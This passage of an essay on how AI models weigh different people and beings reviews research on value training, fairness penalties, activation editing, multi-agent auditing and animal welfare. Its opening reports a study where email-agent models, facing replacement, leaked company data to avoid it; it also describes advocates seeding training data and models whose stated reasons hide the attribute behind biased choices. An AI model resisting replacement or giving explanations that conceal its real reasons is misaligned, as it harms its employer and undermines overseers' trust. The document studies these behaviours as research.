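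The best evidence from larger models concerns a value other than compassion. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained how an assistant should behave and why, and then on example conversations. They tested two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, about four times as many as the Llama model in CaML's main experiments. Each model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that the company might replace it. The researchers measured how often it took harmful actions, such as leaking company data, to avoid being replaced.

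Combining documents and examples cut the rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither documents nor examples alone reduced it nearly as much. This suggests that the CaML experiments may have underestimated the method by mostly testing documents without matching examples. But refusing to sabotage an employer is different from weighing beings equally, and one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough examples that included written reasoning.

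A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues is more relevant to similarity. They first trained one model on documents that explained preferences between cheeses by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. They then trained both models on the same conversations about those preferences. The first model's answers favored cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second's supported more pro-American political positions. Documents can therefore influence which general lesson a model draws from narrow examples. A model trained on examples of good care for a dog and a child could learn to be kind to dogs and children, or it could learn that any being's pain matters. Documents that give the second as the reason for the care might make that lesson more likely.

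None of these studies tests transfer between human groups, the most relevant case for patients from Ohio and Laos. An experimenter could train a model on documents about compassion for people in rural Laos, then have it choose between patients with equal needs from Cambodia, Bolivia and Ohio. If the training helped the Cambodian patients more than the Bolivian ones, the added concern would depend on similarity to the Lao villagers. Training a second model on neutral documents about Laos would separate greater concern from better knowledge of people's needs.

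### Whose values do the documents teach?

People disagree about how much animals matter, and critics can object that document training lets a few advocates decide this for millions of users. Advocates are already trying to influence training data. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* invites the public to generate stories in which AI systems protect animals and digital minds, with $5,000 in prizes. The organisers plan to offer the collection to AI companies.

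Volunteers can also add text to training data without a company's cooperation, because most developers train on Wikipedia. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They trained a small model on the edited passages and an equal number of random Wikipedia passages. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about companies' and politicians' records on animal welfare all came from the volunteers. This is limited cause for alarm, because the random passages were not about animal welfare and the study measured how well the model predicted text, not what opinions it expressed. The edits would also make up a tiny share of a real training set.

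Supporters of document training can reply that no training is neutral. A model that never mentions the animals in a farming plan also reflects somebody's values, even if nobody chose them. CaML's *Compassion in Machine Learning* adds that the group trains models in moral humility, so that they stay uncertain about which beings matter and how much. Seawell and colleagues found little sign of preaching in their coding model. Only 3.9% of its MORU answers contained terms such as "speciesism" or "plant-based", and it gave a user sandwich recipes containing meat without comment. But the sandwich answer scored 0% on ANIMA, the group's own benchmark, which therefore penalises behaviour that the researchers offer as reassurance.

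Even people who share the group's values could also object that the documents rely on invented research and consistently show compassion leading to better results. A model could learn to value compassion for those results and abandon it when it doesn't produce them. Testing the model on cases where helping an animal costs money and brings no other benefit would show whether this happens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that influencing a model in this way does not require deceiving it about the developers' intentions, since developers already shape models openly with artificial conversations. Their argument does not address the concern about false claims in the documents.

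Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the same technique could teach harmful values, and they call on developers to disclose such training and involve many groups in choosing the values. The pro-American model in the cheese experiment shows how easily the method can teach political loyalty. Documents about why a patient's nationality should not affect their care would be much less controversial than documents about animals, and they would address one of the clearest harms that similarity-weighting could cause.

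## Can a model's decisions be made independent of who is affected?

Researchers can make a model's decisions depend much less on race or gender, but none of their methods has removed the dependence completely. Most of the experiments leave out disability, infancy and species. Independence would also be the wrong goal for some beings, because an infant or a wheelchair user often needs something that a typical adult does not, and a model that ignores the difference will serve them badly.

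### From a condition to a penalty

Counterfactual invariance is the requirement that a model's output stay the same when an irrelevant attribute changes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, treat a prompt as a template filled with an attribute, a, and the rest of the case, C. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

P(yes | C, a) = P(yes | C, a′)

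for any two values of the attribute, a and a′. A model that meets this condition for nationality cannot be weighting people by how closely their nationality resembles the one most prominent in its training data. Nor can it be compensating people for coming from a poor country.

Developers can turn the condition into a training signal by adding a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ½(p − p′)²

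Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities of making a given decision in each of the two versions, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose a model chooses between the two kidney patients as follows.

| Version | First patient | Second patient | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From Ohio | From Laos | 70% |
| Swapped | From Laos | From Ohio | 50% |

The gap is 0.2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.02. Training lowers the first figure and raises the second. If both reach 60%, the penalty is zero, but the model still chooses the patient listed first more often. Removing that bias requires a second penalty, on the gap between a patient's chances when listed first and when listed second.

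The penalty also shrinks faster than the bias. Halving the gap to 0.1 cuts the penalty to a quarter, so training does little to reduce a small remaining bias, even though a small bias can deprive the same group of many thousands of appointments a year. A model that refused treatment to everyone would have a penalty of zero, so the formula must keep the ordinary loss.

### Hiding the attribute or asking the model to ignore it

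The simplest methods change only the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tried this on Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or an organ transplant, and varied the age, race and gender of the person affected to make 9,450 questions. They measured bias as the difference in the log odds of a favourable decision compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable decision to 73%.

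Without special instructions, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. Two instructions were particularly good at reducing this bias. One said that discrimination was illegal. The other said that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the person's demographic details, and asked Claude to decide as if they had been removed. Each cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so Claude had not started giving everyone the same answer.

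The success did not carry over to more realistic cases. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real CVs under four different anti-bias instructions. With a bare prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was under 2 percentage points in the four open models. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these gaps favoured Black applicants, and there were smaller gaps between men and women that favoured women.

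Asking the three commercial systems to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's explanations never mentioned race or gender.

Deleting the attribute is a stronger version of the same approach, but other details can reveal it. When Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added one line about a college alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. A Lao patient's first language or vaccination record could be just as revealing. A hospital could remove such details too, but a doctor may need them, and no redaction would make a newborn's medical record look like an adult's.

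### Training on swapped pairs

Demir and colleagues changed the model itself. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), and trained a small Qwen model on pairs where the difference should not matter. The model had first learned from 10,000 prompts in conversations that never mentioned a person, so it started out with little bias but was not very helpful.

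Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the model both more helpful and more biased. In this training, a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, scores several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The procedure doesn't compare the two versions of a prompt. The reward model was also biased. It scored the same answer higher for a white person than for a Black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher for a man than for a woman in 74%.

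An open-ended answer has no single probability to compare, so the researchers compared average rewards. Suppose a model's discharge plans score 8 on average for the patient from Ohio and 6 for the patient from Laos. The penalty is ½(8 − 6)² = 2, and training pushes the two averages together, either by improving the plans for the patient from Laos or by worsening those for the patient from Ohio. The ordinary reward still favours better plans for both patients, which discourages worsening the plans but does not rule it out.

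Equal scores also mean little if the reward model grades the two patients' plans on different scales. The most successful of the four methods tested therefore used a program to swap words such as "he" and "she" in one set of answers, then scored both sets under the same prompt.

All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. One forced the model's next-word probabilities to match across the two versions, which worked well on yes-or-no questions but badly in longer answers. When a user asked about the role of a male change management executive, the resulting model described general management duties. For a female executive, it added promoting gender inclusion and making sure women's voices were heard, a difference that would not have shown up in a forced-choice test.

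Three other language models, acting as judges, rated the most successful method best on the longer answers. Their ratings agreed only modestly after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.26 on these pairs). In another experiment, the researchers mixed in prompts where race or gender did matter and applied the penalty only to the others. The longer answers were again better than with ordinary training, but the gap on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions grew as large as it did without a penalty.

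### Removing the direction that encodes a group

Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal activity while it was making a decision. Race, like the moral concepts mentioned earlier, often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal space. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on texts about two groups and average its internal activity for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction, u, of length 1.
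3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. During a decision, move every internal state to the midpoint.

If v is the original state, the edited state is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the state's position along the direction. Suppose texts about Ohioans average 3 on a direction for nationality and texts about Lao people average 1. The midpoint is 2. A patient whose record puts the model at 2.8 moves to 2, as does one at 1.1, and the rest of the information about both patients stays as it was.

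Editing four open models this way reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to under 1. The directions came from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented scenarios, but they also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to the applicant's race was a college. This is better evidence that the edit generalizes than there was for any of the prompts.

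The edit lowered scores on a broad knowledge exam by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. After a cruder edit that set the position to zero, the Gemma 3 models could not give valid answers.

The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so a hospital that rents a closed model would need the developer to apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. Nationality has far more categories, and one direction may not capture them. Age and disability are harder, because removing the direction for infancy might also remove information the model needs to calculate a baby's dose correctly.

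### Borrowing the preferences of an assembly

Mazeika and colleagues, who measured the exchange rates between lives, also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They modelled it on real assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate on a contested issue. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six Americans with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from census data, and each voted for one of two outcomes.

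The share of votes became the target for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. If q is the share that preferred outcome A, training reduces

loss = − q ln P(A) − (1 − q) ln P(B)

which is lowest when the model chooses A with probability q. If four of the six citizens prefer A, the model should choose it 67% of the time. A second term kept the model's internal activity close to what it had been, to preserve its other abilities.

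On 2,550 questions held back from training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political preferences also moved away from the cluster that most models occupy. Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the model's exchange rates between nationalities moved closer to 1.

Even if the method worked perfectly, the model's decisions could still depend on who is affected. If the assembly preferred to save Americans, the retrained model would learn the same preference. The method offers a more defensible source for a model's values than the accidents of training, but here a language model generated the citizens and may have given them its own biases. Each question also received only six votes, none of them from Laos. Even in a real assembly, infants and animals could not vote.

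### Dividing the decision among several agents

Organisations can also leave the model unchanged and have other agents check its decisions. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a disaster in which patients competed for hospital beds. The two patients in each pair had the same medical condition but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. In one version, a single agent assessed each patient, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, four agents assessed the patients, three allocated the beds and two audited the decisions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

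Dividing the work did not measurably reduce bias. The single agent treated 6.9% of the 1,152 pairs unequally and the team 6.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the work did make problems more visible. An agent checking its own work objected in under 1% of cases, while the separate auditors objected in 7% to 62%, depending on the rule they were checking.

How much bias stayed hidden depended mainly on the auditors' workload.

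| Auditing capacity | Biased outcomes reviewed | Caught, if reviewed | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One review per time step | 65.6% | 85.7% | 43.8% |

Overloaded auditors judged about as well as the others but reviewed fewer cases. When Arslan had them start with the riskiest decisions, they reviewed 91.7% of the biased outcomes. The share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but there were so few biased pairs that this increase could be due to chance.

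A decision counted as risky if it denied a patient a bed or if the stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. The second criterion may be of little use, since Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender when the models they studied explained their biased choices. An auditor could instead change the patient's nationality and ask the allocating agent to decide again. This would take one extra query per attribute and would not depend on stated reasons.

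### What the companies' principles say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to mechanical rules, because rigid rules can go wrong in unforeseen situations, but it keeps strict prohibitions for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. Invariance is a mechanical rule of the kind this approach mostly avoids. A model that uses judgment may respond better to a wheelchair user's needs, but judgment is harder to test than a rule.

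The constitution uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh. According to The Decoder, they are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. A patient whose doctor consults Claude is not a principal. The term covers who can give Claude instructions, not whose interests matter, but the two are easily confused in practice. The tests with caregivers showed that a model that defers to the person giving instructions can fail the person receiving care.

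The advocacy group Animal Ethics reports in *Why current language models should align* (2026) that the constitution refers explicitly to the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, which the group considers a limited step. In another passage of the constitution, quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient nor to dismiss the idea. Neither passage specifies how much the interests of animals, other sentient beings or Claude should count when they conflict with a person's.

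OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024. Thezvi's summary of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups." The second restricts what a model may write about a group, but a model could obey it and still put that group's members at the back of a queue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. This principle helps users more than it helps affected people who never learn that a model was involved.

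Such words may not change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well the company's models adhered to an earlier version, but the models might have behaved the same way without the text. Claude's animal welfare scores improved after Anthropic added a line about animals. That line may not be the cause, because much else changed between the two models. Li and colleagues' experiments with documents about principles are better evidence because they included models trained without the documents, but they did not measure moral weight. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on principles that differ only in a sentence about equal treatment, then give both the same swapped cases.

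### Correcting too far

A correction that is right on average can be wrong in most of the cases it affects. Suppose pretraining leaves a model biased against a group by 0.6 in log odds when it screens job applicants, but unbiased when it allocates hospital appointments. If post-training adds 0.6 in the group's favour everywhere, hiring becomes fair, but a member of the group who should have a 50% chance of getting the next hospital appointment now has about a 65% chance.

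Tamkin and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened to Claude 2.0, whose training included prompts meant to counteract racism and sexism. The model may have generalised from these prompts to favouring the groups concerned. They also suggest that the cause may be that the people who rated its answers had different preferences from the average American voter. They tested neither explanation. The GPT-5 model that favoured Indigenous patients in Gandhi and Balas's hospital decisions may be a later case of the same thing.

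Karvonen and Marks tested whether the models favoured Black and female applicants because the company descriptions praised diversity. Removing that praise left the bias about as large as before, so the praise alone did not explain it.

An invariance penalty is less likely to overshoot than a fixed correction, because it penalises a gap in either direction and falls to zero when the gap closes. Some people would object to closing the gap. Supporters of affirmative action think a fair decision may favour a group that others have treated unjustly, and Tamkin and colleagues leave that dispute to governments and the public. Invariance is compatible with part of this view. A developer who thinks hardship should count can treat it as a relevant fact, so that a patient who has been homeless gets priority whether they come from Ohio or Laos. Only priority based on the group label itself would violate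 invariance.

### When the attribute changes what a person needs

If developers applied an invariance penalty to the swap from "walks" to "uses a wheelchair", they could train a model to write evacuation plans that send everyone down the stairs.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this mistake is widespread in fairness research. They reviewed 37 earlier tests of language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They also wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently. One asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule could make a job applicant remove, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law generally requires the shop to accommodate the hijab.

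They scored ten models on two measures. Difference awareness is the share of real differences that a model recognises. Contextual awareness is the share of the differences it draws that are correct. If a model recognises 700 of 1,000 real differences but wrongly draws 300 others, it scores 0.7 on both. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure.

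Telling models to be unbiased made them worse at recognising differences in almost every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences made them better at recognising real ones, but they also drew more distinctions where none belonged. More capable models drew fewer false distinctions but were no better at recognising real ones.

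The questions do not cover medical needs, where the stakes are often higher, but the same reasoning applies. A better condition lets an attribute affect the output only through what the person needs. If n stands for a full description of those needs, the condition becomes

P(output | n, a) = P(output | n, a′)

In the earlier notation, when the model learns that a patient uses a wheelchair, it may change its estimate of the stake, u, but not the weight, w. Two people who need a step-free exit should both get one, whether the reason is a wheelchair or a broken leg.

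Somebody still has to decide which differences reflect a need. Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into those where the attribute should not matter (1,737), those where it should (379) and those where either answer was acceptable (466). They acknowledge that people could dispute these labels. A language model assigned them, following a written policy, so its errors could affect the training. If it labeled deafness as irrelevant to a question about fire alarms, the penalty would train the new model to ignore deafness there too.

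### What infants and animals need instead

Hospitals commonly ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Suppose an AI system gives the next dose of painkiller to whoever reports the highest number. It does not use age, so it passes any test that changes a patient's age but not the reported number. But a newborn cannot report a number, so the system may treat the newborn last or not at all.

Making the system ignore age would not help, because it needs the information that newborns feel pain, that their faces, cries and heart rates give evidence of it, and that a missing pain score does not mean an absence of pain. This information is a positive account of an interest, meaning a description of what is good or bad for a being and how an observer can tell. Adults need such an account less, because they can usually speak for themselves and the training text already describes most of what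 matters to them.

Hiding who is affected can even make a model fall back on a default person. If a developer removed every sign that a patient was an infant, the model would probably assume an adult, as models do when a text says only "a person", and recommend an adult's dose.

The swap test does not work when a human replaces an animal. A prompt about a patient from Ohio still makes sense if the patient comes from Laos instead, but replacing a caged hen with a human changes the body, the needs and the possible remedies, so there is no reason for the two outputs to match. Swapping the hen for a duck would make more sense, but a model that ignored both birds would pass the test.

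A positive account would describe a hen's interests in avoiding pain, moving about and dust-bathing, and identify which housing frustrates them. People could agree on that account and still disagree about how much those interests count against a farmer's income or a child's dinner. Animal Ethics proposes a modest rule for acting on such an account, that AI systems should avoid causing significant suffering when doing so requires no significant sacrifice of other goals. The group would prefer that systems give full consideration to all sentient beings, but thinks this rule is achievable sooner.

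The rule does not set a moral weight for hens relative to people, and it would have prohibited the simulated tractors from driving over animals when a detour used no extra fuel. But "significant" is vague. An egg producer could call any increase in the price of eggs a significant sacrifice, and the rule would then change little for hens that are caged to save money. Developers who adopted the rule would have to state how large a sacrifice a system should accept to spare an animal a given amount of suffering, which would mean choosing a moral weight.
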